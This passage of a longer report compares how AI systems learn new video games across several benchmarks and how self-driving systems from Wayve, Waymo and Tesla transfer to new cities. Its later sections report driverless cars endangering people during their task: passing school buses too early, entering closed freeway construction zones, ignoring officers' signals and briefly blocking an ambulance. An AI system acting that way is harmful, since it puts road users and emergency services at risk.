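Adults have an advantage over DQN because, as Tsividis and colleagues concede, they come to a game with a working visual system, whereas DQN has to learn to see from scratch. A 20-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day has also had about 117,000 hours of watching, moving and handling things, compared with about 45,000 hours of practice for DQN across all 49 of its games. The person's experience helps with every new game, while DQN had to start over with each one.

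If people may use what they learned before the test, it seems reasonable to let machines do so too. Pretraining would then be the equivalent of a person's earlier life, and the fair measure would be how much play each needs after meeting the new game. The evidence supports this view, because both people and machines depend heavily on what they already know. In the results on exposures, the network learned about four in five of the mechanics with pretraining on other games, but only about half without it. People in the experiment by Dubey and colleagues also became far slower when their usual assumptions no longer applied.

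The comparison becomes unfair when the pretraining data includes the solution to a game, such as a walkthrough of *Pokémon Red*. Many people have also read walkthroughs or played similar games, so the line between fair and unfair comparisons is not perfectly clear. It is clearest for games that nobody outside the test has seen.

Researchers also disagree about where human knowledge comes from. Lake and colleagues argue that people have basic concepts of objects, space, number and other agents from birth or soon after, and that these make later learning fast. If they are right, pretraining has to stand in for evolution as well as childhood, and nobody knows how to convert either into hours of play or amounts of text. Language models also train on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime. That counts against them as efficient learners overall, but it matters much less for judging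 how quickly a trained system will learn its next game.

For that narrower question, pretraining is a fair counterpart as long as the game is really new. By this measure, the best models are no longer slow, at least at small puzzle games. Astra needed fewer moves than the human baseline on nearly all ARC-AGI-3 levels.

### A hundred games from the popular charts

All ARC-AGI-3 games share one grid and the same few controls, but the games people choose to play differ much more. In *AI GAMESTORE*, Ying, Truong and colleagues (2026) propose measuring general intelligence by how well a machine learns all the games that people might design for one another, compared with people who get the same amount of play. As a first step, they built 100 games based on existing popular ones.

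The researchers started with the App Store's top 100 games in each of five categories in 15 countries (7,500 entries) and added 500 independent games from the online store Steam. They kept games with at least 10,000 reviews and an average rating above 4.5 out of 5. A language model then selected those that a person could reasonably play within a few minutes and that would work as a simple program with a score. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote a new version of each. The researchers played these versions and asked for corrections until the games worked, which took about five rounds per game. The whole process took roughly half an hour per game.

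The researchers recruited 106 people online, and each played ten of the games for two minutes apiece. Seven models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others played the same games for two minutes of game time. The game paused after each second of play while the model chose its next actions, and the model could keep notes.

The best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of the games, according to the paper's summary. The overall figure for the top model was 8.5% of the median human score, and it needs some care. It is a geometric mean, which multiplies the scores together before taking a root, and Ying and colleagues raised any score below 1% to 1% first. A model that equalled the median person on half of the games and got nowhere on the other half would therefore come out at:

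√(100% × 1%) = 10%

The models' results were similarly uneven, but lower. They achieved almost nothing on 30% to 40% of the games and scored between 10% and 30% of the human level on most of the rest. They beat the median person on a few easy games where a simple strategy was enough.

Three people rated how much each game required each of seven abilities. Models did worst on games that relied on memory, planning or working out how the game's world behaves. Their scores also fell sharply as games required more of these abilities at once. Slow reactions don't seem to explain much of this, because the models did about as badly on puzzles and turn-based games, where timing mattered little.

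People who had played the originals may have had an advantage, since participants in a separate study rated the new versions' mechanics as very similar, at 85.6 out of 100. But models had probably trained on descriptions of the same popular games. A more serious limitation is the age of the models, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. ARC-AGI-3 scores have risen so far since then that the 8.5% can't be taken as a measure of the best models of late 2026.

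### Thousands of games by independent developers

*PlaySuite* (Varghese, Vettoruzzo and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 5,734 games. Nearly all came from itch.io, a site where independent developers publish their work, and 104 came from PyWeek, a contest for games written in Python. Few of the games have walkthroughs, but the researchers can't rule out that the models' training data included some of the games' code. The models got each game's title, genre and any instructions from the developer. If those didn't explain the controls, the models had to find them by trial and error.

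The games have no common scoring system, so another AI model looked at a recording of each attempt and rated its progress from 0 (none) to 4 (completed). An attempt could get a 2 just by raising the game score or reaching a new area. The model's ratings were within one level of a person's 90.4% of the time, and two people's ratings were that close 93.0% of the time.

Varghese and colleagues tested 14 open models, the largest with about 30 billion weights. The highest average on the itch.io games was 1.02 out of 4. Without a record of its earlier moves, the best model reached level 2 in only 19.5% of its attempts. The models did best at simulation and strategy games and worst at puzzles and adventures. In one game, Gemma 3 wrote that the instructions were to use the arrow keys, then kept pressing "d", although nothing happened.

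The most telling result on learning speed is that the models, on average, made the most progress with no record of what they had just done and the least with a record of the last ten turns. People improve at a new game by noticing what their last few attempts did, but that information apparently hindered most of these models more than it helped them. Some, including Gemma 4 26B, did better with three turns of history than with none.

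These were fairly small open models, so PlaySuite reveals little about Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. But it includes enough games to help show how many a test of breadth needs. The researchers repeatedly ranked the models on 50 itch.io games drawn at random. These rankings typically resembled the full one closely, with a correlation of 0.85, but the same model came first in both only 49% of the time. With 2,000 games, that rose to 87.5%. So a benchmark of a few dozen games can separate strong players from weak ones, but which model comes first may be partly luck.

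The models also ranked in much the same order in every genre. A model that was good at racing games tended to be good at strategy games too, which suggests that the models differed in a general ability to play games as well as in particular skills.

### Winning any game in the top 100

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, and his colleagues proposed a harder test in a 2026 paper. To pass, an AI system must be able to win any of the top 100 games on Steam or the App Store without having trained on them, in the playing time a person would need. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can’t Beat a New Video Game* puts that time at perhaps tens of hours. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* quotes the researchers as saying the field is "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this.

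Togelius and his colleagues object to each of the main methods for a different reason. Reinforcement learning needs far more play than a person does, and the agent it produces may fail if colours or positions on the screen change slightly. Programs that search through future moves need a fast and accurate simulator, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models have trained mostly on text instead of on sequences of play, and they lack good ways to build up knowledge during a long game. Their successes have often relied on harnesses made for the particular game. Togelius and his colleagues also point out that good games suit human intuition and common sense, so ordinary life is a kind of preparation for them.

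Some of these claims are now out of date. The near-perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games contradict the researchers' claim that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen. The gains from practice at *Earthborne Rangers* weaken the objection about building up knowledge. Training on sequences of play is also now common, and it helped Game2Player's model even on games the model had not trained on.

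None of these results combines all the conditions of the challenge. A new commercial game can demand quick reactions, good vision and a memory of what happened ten hours ago, without a walkthrough. ARC-AGI-3 games take people only a few minutes. *Earthborne Rangers* takes hours, but Epoch AI's version is in text and comes with a rulebook. *Portal* is a real commercial game, but its solutions are online and the game paused until Astra made each move. Astra does much worse when a game doesn't pause.

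The challenge would also be awkward to run. Popular games attract guides within days, so a fair test would have to use new releases. Some games have no clear way to win. Each mission in *Red Dead Redemption* has a definite end, but much of the point is to live as an outlaw in the Old West. The human times would be uncertain too, because people choose the games they like and few would finish every game on a chart. At 30 hours a game, one person would need 3,000 hours to attempt all 100, or about a year and a half of full-time play, so the times would probably have to come from many players.

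## One driving system in many cities and countries

Each computer game has its own rules. Driving changes much less from place to place, but drivers in London keep left, while drivers in San Francisco keep right and may usually turn right at a red light. Developers disagree about how much of this local information to give the car in advance and how much it should infer from its sensors.

### From sensors to a planned path

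A self-driving car takes pictures with cameras and often collects readings from radar and lidar, which measure distance with radio waves and laser pulses. Its software uses this data to plan a path, typically a list of points where the car should be over the next few seconds. Control software turns the path into steering and braking, and the cycle repeats a fraction of a second later.

The older way to build driving software is to divide it into separate modules. Suppose a cyclist is coming up behind a parked van. One module detects the cyclist and the van, a second predicts that the cyclist will swing out, and a third plans a path that leaves room. A high-definition map, prepared in advance, gives the exact positions of lane edges, stop lines and traffic lights. Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world* (2025) describes such systems as depending on both the map and thousands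 of hand-written rules.

The alternative is end-to-end learning, in which one network goes from the sensor readings to the path. In its simplest form this is imitation learning, with an error such as

error = average of (planned position − human driver's position)²

Suppose the human driver slowed for a cyclist and was 10 metres further on after one second and 18 metres after two, while the network's plan was 11 and 21 metres. The gaps are 1 and 3 metres, so the mean squared error is (1 + 9)/2 = 5, and training adjusts the weights to reduce it. Nobody has to label the cyclist. The network learns to detect cyclists because that helps it predict what the driver did.

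Errors can build up when a system learns to drive by imitation. A car that drifts half a metre off the human's path is in a position that the recordings seldom contain, so its next decision may be worse. Developers therefore also run closed-loop tests, usually in a simulator, where each decision changes what the car encounters next.

If a modular car brakes for no apparent reason, engineers can check whether the detector reported something that wasn't there. But a module passes on only the kinds of information its designers planned for. If the detector reports just "cyclist" and a position, the planner doesn't receive the fact that the cyclist was looking over her shoulder. An end-to-end network can use such cues, but its mistakes are harder to diagnose. A map helps when a lorry hides the stop line, but somebody has to make one for every city and keep it up to date.

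### How far the designs still differ

Wayve, a British company founded in 2017, comes closest to pure end-to-end learning among the three best-known developers. Its network replaces what The Robot Report calls the modular "sense-plan-act" design and needs no high-definition map. Tesla's software relies on cameras. In version 12, released to customers in 2024, a network trained end to end replaced most of the hand-written code for city driving.

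Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, still uses lidar, radar, cameras and detailed maps, but its system can no longer be described as a set of hand-written rules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a large driving model with a fast part that combines the sensor readings and a slower part, built with Gemini, that interprets unusual scenes. Both feed a network that predicts what other road users will do and proposes paths. Waymo trains these parts together, then trains smaller models, which run in the car, to copy the large one. The system also produces intermediate outputs that engineers can inspect, and it separately checks each proposed path.

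The companies also no longer differ clearly in the sensors they use. Wayve's software can take in radar and lidar, and a Nissan system planned for Japan in the 2027 financial year will combine Nissan's and Wayve's work with lidar, according to EVMagz. The clearest remaining difference is what each company prepares before its cars enter a new city.

### What Wayve meant by "zero-shot"

In 2025 Wayve took one driving model on a tour of cities in Europe, North America and Japan without retraining it for any region. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) reports on the first 90 cities, which took 90 days. By then the model had driven for over 10,000 hours, half of them in dense urban areas. The routes included hairpin bends in the Alps and narrow backstreets in Yokohama.

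Only some of the 90 cities were "sight unseen". Wayve had no earlier data from 14% of them (about 13 cities), and only a little data, from carmakers and other partners, for another 47% (about 42). It presumably had more for the remaining 35 or so. Its own test cars had already been to 38% of the 90.

The full tour was a better test. By February 2026, Wayve (2026) was reporting that the tour had covered more than 500 cities. The company had no local data from 219 of them, or around 40%, a much larger share than on the first legs. It had less than 10 kilometres of driving from 260 cities and less than 100 kilometres from another 81. The 260 may include the 219, in which case at least 341 cities were new or nearly new to the model. If the groups are separate, the total is 560, which is almost every city on the tour.

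Wayve calls its driving zero-shot in every city on the tour because it did no city-specific tuning, but the original training data included some of them. In those cities, the tour tested whether one model could drive everywhere without adjustment, which is useful to a carmaker. It tested whether the model could drive somewhere new only in the cities missing from the training data. NitroGen's tests had the same ambiguity.

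A city can also be new to the model without being very different from places it trained on. In slides about the tour, Wayve gives Varese in Italy and Minato in Japan as examples of cities where it had no data. Minato is probably the district in central Tokyo, which is legally a city. Wayve runs one of its four data-collecting fleets in Tokyo, so the model may have trained on streets a few minutes' drive away. The model's training data came from over 70 countries, and the tour included all the fleets' home countries, so in most cases Wayve held out a single city rather than a whole country.

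People supervised all this driving, and Wayve has not published how often they had to take over. Without that number, "drove in 500 cities" is hard to interpret. The first 10,000 hours would have included 10,000 interventions if supervisors took over once an hour, but only ten if they took over once every thousand hours. A Level 2 product could be useful at the first rate, but a car with nobody in it couldn't operate safely at either rate without some other way of handling the situations where people took over.

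### How much local data helped

Wayve's entry into new countries is more informative, because it compared the model's performance before and after training on local data. The figures come from Automotive World's *Wayve demonstrates generalizable AI driving in the US*, which reprints a company announcement, and from EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* and EVMagz:

| Change | Local or vehicle data | Reported result |
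|---|---|---|
| UK to US | none | well below UK level |
| UK to US | 100 hours | 5 times better than at first |
| UK to US | 500 hours in total | 40 times better, close to UK level |
| UK and US to Germany | none | 3 times better than the first US results |
| Into Japan | 1% of training data | 2 times better within a month |
| To a new type of car | 100 hours | 8 times better than at first |

The American results are evidence both for and against broad transfer. Five hundred hours is very little data for a new country, and Wayve collected it in eight weeks, so the model must have brought most of its driving ability from Britain. But a fortyfold improvement means that the zero-shot model performed about a fortieth as well as the adapted one, on whatever scale Wayve used. Zero-shot driving was a starting point for more training, at least for that first move abroad.

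Wayve attributes the better start in Germany to more varied training data. That is plausible, and the company also found that training on several countries together improved performance in all of them more than local data alone. But the model had trained only in Britain before it had to switch to the right side of the road in the US, and it already knew how to drive on the right when it reached Germany. Its better start there could therefore reflect this familiarity as well as more general experience. If Wayve used the same scale throughout, the threefold advantage in Germany still left the model below the level it had reached in the US after 100 hours.

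The Japanese figures are harder to interpret. EVMagz reports that after three months Wayve had a global model with 2% Japanese data, and that performance had risen by up to 275% in Japan, 210% in the US, 190% in Germany and 150% in the UK. Since performance also rose in the UK, Japanese data probably accounts for only part of the gain in Japan. UKTN's *Wayve brings embodied AI driving to Japan* (2025) notes that the company measured the early improvement on an internal metric. Without knowing the metric or the starting level, outsiders can't tell how often the improved car still needed help.

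London is a useful check on all these claims because Wayve has tested there for years. In September 2026, Wayve and Uber began offering supervised rides to the public in the city (Wayve, 2026). The Straits Times' *Uber, Wayve launch London's first robotaxi service* reports that the companies had authorisation for 15 supervised vehicles and could not say when they would remove the supervisors. During a demonstration, the supervisor briefly took control at a junction near Big Ben. British law is part of the reason for the supervisors, so their presence doesn't prove that the cars need them. As of September, Wayve had shown that its model could drive under supervision in hundreds of cities, but it had no public service without a person at the wheel.

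### Waymo: one city at a time

Waymo has gone much further in removing the driver, but in far fewer places. Before it offers rides in a city, it maps the streets in detail using human-driven cars. The system then drives with a trained specialist behind the wheel, and the company compares its performance with that in cities it already serves to find local differences. According to Waymo (2026), a formal safety review comes before driverless operation on public roads. Employees ride without a specialist first, then the public.

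Waymo now gets through these stages much faster than it used to. It began fully driverless rides for the public in San Francisco in 2022 and in Los Angeles in 2024. In November 2025, Waymo's *Safe, Routine, Ready* (2025) announced driverless operation in five more cities within a few weeks and called this routine for a "generalizable Driver". In July 2026, Waymo (2026) announced plans for employee-only rides in Denver, Las Vegas, San Diego and Tampa. By mid-October, anyone could hail a car in San Diego and Tampa.

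By 3 November Waymo was operating in 15 US cities, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). Quartz (2026) lists eleven that came before the summer's four:

- Atlanta, Miami, Nashville and Orlando in the south-east
- Austin, Dallas, Houston and San Antonio in Texas
- Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco in the west

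In each of these cities, the cars stay inside a fixed area. That area was 24 square miles in Las Vegas in October, and 210 in Los Angeles before the latest expansion. Waymo told AFP in September that it intended to carry passengers in London with nobody behind the wheel by the end of the year, if the government approved. It also hopes to carry its first riders in Toronto in 2028.

The faster expansion is good evidence that what Waymo's system learned in one city carries over to the next. If each one had required a new driving system, the company could hardly have added so many cities in a year. But the expansion doesn't show that the system can drive in a new city without preparation, because Waymo maps the city and tests there first. Waymo doesn't publish how much it has to change the system for each city, and the public record doesn't show how well the car would drive without a map.

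When many cities share one driving system, they also share its faults. On 11 November 2026, California banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways after several drove into a construction zone. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere it offered them, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). It kept its city-street service and continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel. Waymo still served the same number of cities, but its operational design domain was considerably narrower in five of its markets.

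### Tesla: supervised in many countries, driverless in a few cities

The system Tesla sells to customers, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), is easy to confuse with the company's taxi service. It works in about 20 markets, including Canada, Mexico, Australia and South Korea, according to *Musk sees unsupervised Tesla FSD worldwide in 2027* (2026). It is a Level 2 system everywhere, so the driver remains responsible.

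The number of countries partly reflects how approval works. The Dutch vehicle authority tested the system for more than 18 months on its own track and on public roads before approving it in April 2026. Other EU countries can accept the Dutch decision without repeating the tests. Tesla Mag's *FSD en Europe et en France* (2026) counted ten that had done so by 20 November, and Italy followed later that month. A dozen European countries have therefore authorised the system, but that doesn't mean each one tested it on local roads, and the lack of approval in France isn't evidence that it would fail there.

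Tesla began to release a version of its driving system in mainland China on 4 December. The system can turn at junctions, change lanes and follow a route, but it can't yet pass through expressway toll gates. The first release used two software versions. So cars in Austin, Amsterdam and Shanghai may have different weights, even if their systems share a product name or basic design.

Tesla's system covers a much smaller area without a human supervisor. Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026) reports that unsupervised Model Y taxis have run in Dallas since April. *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised* (Bonk, 2026) reports that in August the Austin fleet also appeared to be running without human monitors. The Cybercab, a two-seater with no steering wheel or pedals, carries the public in both cities,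 and Tesla has announced a Miami service for 12 December.

BGR's *What's The Difference Between A Tesla Cybercab And A Robotaxi?* lists further areas, including Houston, San Antonio, Orlando, Tampa, Las Vegas and the San Francisco Bay Area, but not all of them have driverless cars. Teslarati's *Tesla, Zoox, Waymo get clear path for robotaxi airport pickups in California* (2026) reports that every car in Tesla's California ride service has a human safety driver, and that the state treats the service like a limousine company.

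Mileage figures can also be hard to compare. Tesla announced in December that its taxis had driven 10 million autonomous miles. Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company didn't make clear whether this included supervised miles. Waymo's count of 270 million miles through the end of June includes only fully autonomous driving.

Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told shareholders on 3 December that unsupervised driving would work worldwide in 2027, with government approval as the only constraint. The shareholder who had asked the question, from Mexico City, said the supervised system worked well there but still needed help with leaving and parking. Supervised use in 20 markets makes worldwide coverage more credible than it would be without that experience. But Musk's prediction depends mainly on how often those cars would crash if their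 drivers stopped correcting them, which supervised use doesn't tell us.

### What controlled tests add

Researchers can use public datasets to make comparisons that companies don't publish, but many standard tests aren't designed to measure transfer to new places. For instance, the driving dataset nuScenes contains scenes from Boston and Singapore, and its usual training and test sets each include both cities, so a good score doesn't show how well a system would work in a third city.

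*Train in Germany, Test in the USA* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) trained networks to find cars in 3D on recordings from one dataset and tested them on others, including training on German recordings and testing on American ones. Accuracy fell drastically, mainly because American cars are larger and the networks drew boxes of the wrong size around them. A simple correction for the average size of local cars recovered much of the lost accuracy.

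That result fits Wayve's rapid gains from small amounts of local data. A network can appear to fail badly in a new country because of one wrong assumption that is quick to correct. But detecting cars is only part of driving, and adjusting a single number can't account for a local habit such as who gives way on a narrow street.

Waymo has also studied how much a driving system improves with more data and computing. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 500,000 hours of driving to predict the movements of road users and plan the car's own path. Error fell as a power law in computing, so each doubling of the computing budget cut it by a similar proportion. Results also improved in closed-loop tests.

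They found that the best model size grows 1.5 times as fast as the best amount of data, in the sense that its exponent is 1.5 times as large. If computing grows with the product of the two, this gives roughly

model size ∝ computing^0.6, data ∝ computing^0.4

With ten times the computing, a developer should make the model about four times as large and use about two and a half times as much data, so adding driving hours alone is not the best use of more computing. The study also looked briefly at learning from the recorded movements of other vehicles, which would give a company far more examples than its own cars provide. But the study doesn't show how well a larger model would drive in a city missing from the data. Better prediction on familiar kinds of road may help there, but testing this would require a city kept out of the training data.

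GIGAFLOW, by contrast, uses no recordings of human driving. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner and colleagues at Apple, 2025) describes the simulator, in which copies of one policy share the roads and learn by reinforcement learning, with rewards for reaching their destinations and penalties for such things as collisions. The policy also receives settings that specify what kind of road user it is and how it should behave, so the same weights can drive a truck cautiously or a car impatiently. Because each copy has to respond to the others, training includes a huge variety of traffic that nobody had to design.

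The policy drove 1.6 billion kilometres this way, which would take one person driving 15,000 kilometres a year more than 100,000 years. It then beat the previous best results on three benchmarks (CARLA, nuPlan and one based on Waymo's public data) without further training on them. The last two replay real traffic situations, and nuPlan's come from three American cities and Singapore. In the researchers' own simulator, the policy averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents.

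This is probably the clearest published example of broad transfer in driving, because one set of weights was tested on new roads, in new simulators and sometimes alongside recorded human drivers it had never trained with. But the policy received the positions of lanes and other road users directly, so it never had to find a cyclist in a camera image or decide whether a faded line marked a lane, tasks that vary a great deal from country to country. The experiment suggests that driving decisions transfer well once a system knows what is around it.

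### Moving to a different vehicle

A driving system can also be moved to a different vehicle on the same roads. A new truck may have its cameras and lidar in different positions, take longer to stop, or swing wider on a turn. A network that has learned how one vehicle responds could misjudge all of these.

In June 2026 the Canadian company Waabi (2026) reported that it had moved its driving system from a Peterbilt 579 truck to a Volvo VNL Autonomous without fine-tuning or any new data, simulated or real. The two trucks differ in shape, sensors and control systems. Waabi says the Volvo drove on highways and city streets without human intervention from the first mile.

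If that holds over long distances, it is a stronger result than Wayve's. Wayve's system improved eightfold after 100 hours of data from a new type of car, so it must have started well below its eventual level. But Waabi gives no mileage, and its description would fit a few uneventful trips as well as a thousand. Both vehicles are also heavy trucks from established makers. Training like GIGAFLOW's could make such transfer less surprising, because a new truck may fall within the range of vehicle sizes and handling that a policy has already trained on.

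### Does any one network both drive and play games?

Google's research comes closest to joining the two fields. Hwang, Xu and colleagues (2024) at Waymo built *EMMA*, an experimental driving model, by training a version of Gemini on driving tasks. EMMA takes in camera images, a route instruction such as "turn left" and the car's recent movements, and writes the planned path as text, in a series of coordinate pairs. It can also list the objects around the car and describe the layout of the road, and training it on these tasks together improved its performance on each. The researchers note that it could handle only a few frames at a time, did not use lidar or radar, and needed a lot of computing. EMMA is separate from the system in Waymo's taxis.

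Like EMMA, SIMA 2 began as a version of Gemini, but DeepMind trained it on gameplay and Waymo trained EMMA on driving, so the two have different weights. Neither company has published a test of its system on the other's task. The systems are related in much the same way as two copies of the Multi-Game Decision Transformer that were fine-tuned separately, one on Pong and the other on Space Invaders. Their shared origin is evidence that general training on pictures and text is a good starting point for both tasks, but not that training on a game such as *No Man's Sky* would make a car drive more safely.

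Gato used one set of weights for Atari games and a real robot arm, but it didn't drive on roads. No published system appears to use a single trained network both to play a wide range of computer games and to drive on roads. A general-purpose model such as GPT-6 Astra can play many games and could also look at a photograph of a junction and suggest what to do, but it would be far too slow to control the car directly. In Tang and colleagues' live games, models took 3 to 11 seconds per action, during which a car at 30 miles an hour would travel about 40 to 150 metres.

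Combining games and driving in one network would be fairly easy in principle, since Gato's developers could have added driving recordings to its 604 tasks. Showing that the combination improved driving would take more work. Researchers would have to train two otherwise identical networks on the same driving data, add games to the training of only one, and compare how well they drove in a city that neither had trained on.

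## Weather, rare events and human help in driving

A car that drives well in an unfamiliar city has mostly shown that it can handle ordinary traffic there. The situations that cause trouble, such as a flooded underpass or a police officer waving cars through a red light, may not come up in months of driving. A system can therefore have an excellent average record and still handle unusual conditions badly.

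Suppose a fleet of taxis drives 10 million miles, of which 10,000 are on flooded roads. On ordinary roads the cars fail about once in 10 million miles, and in floods about once in 10,000. The fleet will have about two failures, or one per 5 million miles, which looks good even though the cars fail a thousand times as often in floods. If the company stops driving in floods, its failure rate halves without any improvement in the software.

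### How many miles it takes to measure a rare event

Take an event that happens once in 10 million miles on average. If each occurrence is independent of the others, the chance of seeing none in *n* miles is

P(none) = e^(−n / 10,000,000)

If an event happens once in 10 million miles on average, there is a 37% chance that cars will drive 10 million miles without encountering it. They must drive 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once, since e^(−3) is about 0.05. By the same calculation, a developer whose cars have driven 30 million miles without such an event can be 95% confident that it happens less than once in 10 million miles on average.

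Estimating the rate takes far more driving, because the margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of events, *k*:

95% margin of error ≈ ±1.96 / √k

To know the rate to within 20%, a developer needs (1.96 / 0.2)², or about 96 events, which means 960 million miles. Waymo's driverless total passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA, and stood at 270 million at the end of June 2026. At that pace of about 170 million miles a year, the measurements would take this long:

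| Goal | Expected events | Miles | Time at Waymo's pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 95% chance of seeing the event | 3 | 30 million | 9 weeks |
| Its rate to within 50% | 15 | 150 million | 11 months |
| Its rate to within 20% | 96 | 960 million | over 5 years |
| Its rate to within 10% | 384 | 3.8 billion | over 22 years |

These figures are optimistic. Developers update their software every few weeks or months, and miles driven on an old version are weaker evidence about a new one. For an event that happens once in 10 million miles driven in snow, only snowy miles count, so a fleet that does 1% of its driving in snow would need a hundred times as long. Cars that share software also tend to make the same mistake in the same place, so their failures aren't fully independent.

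### Rain, snow, fog and darkness

Heavy rain blurs camera images and scatters lidar pulses, but Waymo's most visible trouble has been with standing water, whose depth is hard to judge from the surface. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* reports that Waymo taxis blocked flooded streets in San Francisco on 18 November 2026 and that the company suspended service across the Bay Area. It did so again on the morning of 23 November, this time because storms were forecast. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company gave no date for a full return but planned to resume gradually as the weather improved.

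An accident in April shows that detecting water isn't enough. An empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of a road with a 40 mph speed limit. The car detected water that might be too deep, but it only slowed down and kept going, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The flood swept it into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026).

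Waymo recalled all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles. While it worked on a lasting fix, the company used weather-related controls and map changes to keep the cars away from places and times with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. This interim remedy made the fleet safer by restricting where and when it could drive.

A driverless car service must know where floods will be to keep its cars out of them. In May, a storm in Atlanta left an empty Waymo car stuck in deep water before the National Weather Service had issued any warning or advisory, the company told CBS News (*Waymo expands service pause affecting Atlanta to 4 Texas cities*). Waymo then paused service in Atlanta, Nashville and four Texas cities. It told AccuWeather that its cars can drive in heavy rain, but that it may suspend service when rain is intense or flash floods are possible.

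Snow hides lane markings and kerbs, sticks to sensors and lengthens stopping distances. Waymo opened in Denver in September 2026, but in late November it was still testing its vehicles in snow and other winter conditions, according to the Los Angeles Times, so its service there does not yet show that the system can handle a Denver winter. The company built its newer taxi, the Ojai, to perform better in bad weather.

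Fog, dust and low sun can leave a camera image with almost no usable detail. Radar still works well in fog and dust, while lidar loses range in thick fog. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) relies on cameras alone. Tesla began removing radar in 2021, and Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes Elon Musk as arguing at the time that people drive with eyes and a brain, so cameras and neural networks should be enough.

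Since this is a Level 2 system, the driver is supposed to take over when the cameras can't see. Tesla's software has a "degradation detection system" to recognise when this happens and alert the driver. In October 2024 the US regulator, NHTSA, began investigating whether it works. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) covers nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired its view, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before impact. When the agency reviewed Tesla's responses, it found more crashes in similar conditions, in which the system lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

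Tesla began developing an update to the detection system in June 2024. According to the company's own analysis, the update might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also believes Tesla may have reported too few such crashes because of gaps in its data.

In March 2026 the agency upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, often the last stage before a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles, according to Jalopnik. In July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asked Tesla how far its system can detect and classify objects in fog, smoke and glare. It also requested everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The analysis appears to still be open.

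Darkness is less of an obstacle. NHTSA leaves ordinary night driving and rain out of its definition of reduced visibility because headlights and wipers can deal with them. Lidar supplies its own light, and Waymo's taxis run through the night.

### School buses

Drivers in Texas must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, and stay stopped until it has finished loading. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped correctly and then drove off too early.

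NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces this failure in a rare situation to a general change in how Waymo's software predicts what other road users will do, released that August. The software tries not to hold up priority vehicles, including school buses, and this feature had caused no such problem before the change. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus and moved the car on to clear the way.

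The release went into wide use in mid-September. The first known incident was on 22 September, and Waymo linked 12 traffic citations to the fault between 25 September and 14 November. Its fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so it received roughly one such citation per 1.2 million miles. In November, Waymo updated every affected car so that staying stopped for the bus takes priority over moving out of the way. None of these incidents involved a collision.

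On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether Waymo's fix for the school bus violations had been adequate, because most of the incidents it knew of had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

Human drivers are not a high standard for safety around school buses. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that the company's cars were safer around them than people, noting that Austin's school district had been recording more than 10,000 violations by human drivers a year. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* put Waymo's total in the city at about two dozen. Human drivers in Austin vastly outnumber Waymo's cars, so a fair comparison would need the number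 of buses each group encountered. The software fault is still notable because the cars had already recognised the bus and stopped for it.

### Roadworks and police officers

Errors around roadworks have been harder to fix. In April 2026, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past signs marking a ramp as closed and into freeway construction zones six times, five of them on the same day. The company restricted freeway driving, made changes and then resumed it. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

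According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the fault occurred because the cars sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and the software sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards. By the end of June, Waymo had installed software meant to recognise the zones better, rank them correctly against other hazards and slow the car whenever it might be in one.

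It wasn't enough to keep the taxis out of closed freeway lanes. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026) reports eight such incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. California's ban followed, and Waymo took its taxis off freeways nationwide. The company filed another recall on 19 November but had no remedy ready, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from these events.

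At an emergency scene, a car may have to obey a person instead of traffic signs and lights. FOX 4's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in Dallas* reports that, according to Austin police, Waymo's cars have ignored officers' hand signals and driven around barricades. It also says a video showed a Waymo car briefly blocking an ambulance that was on its way to a shooting.

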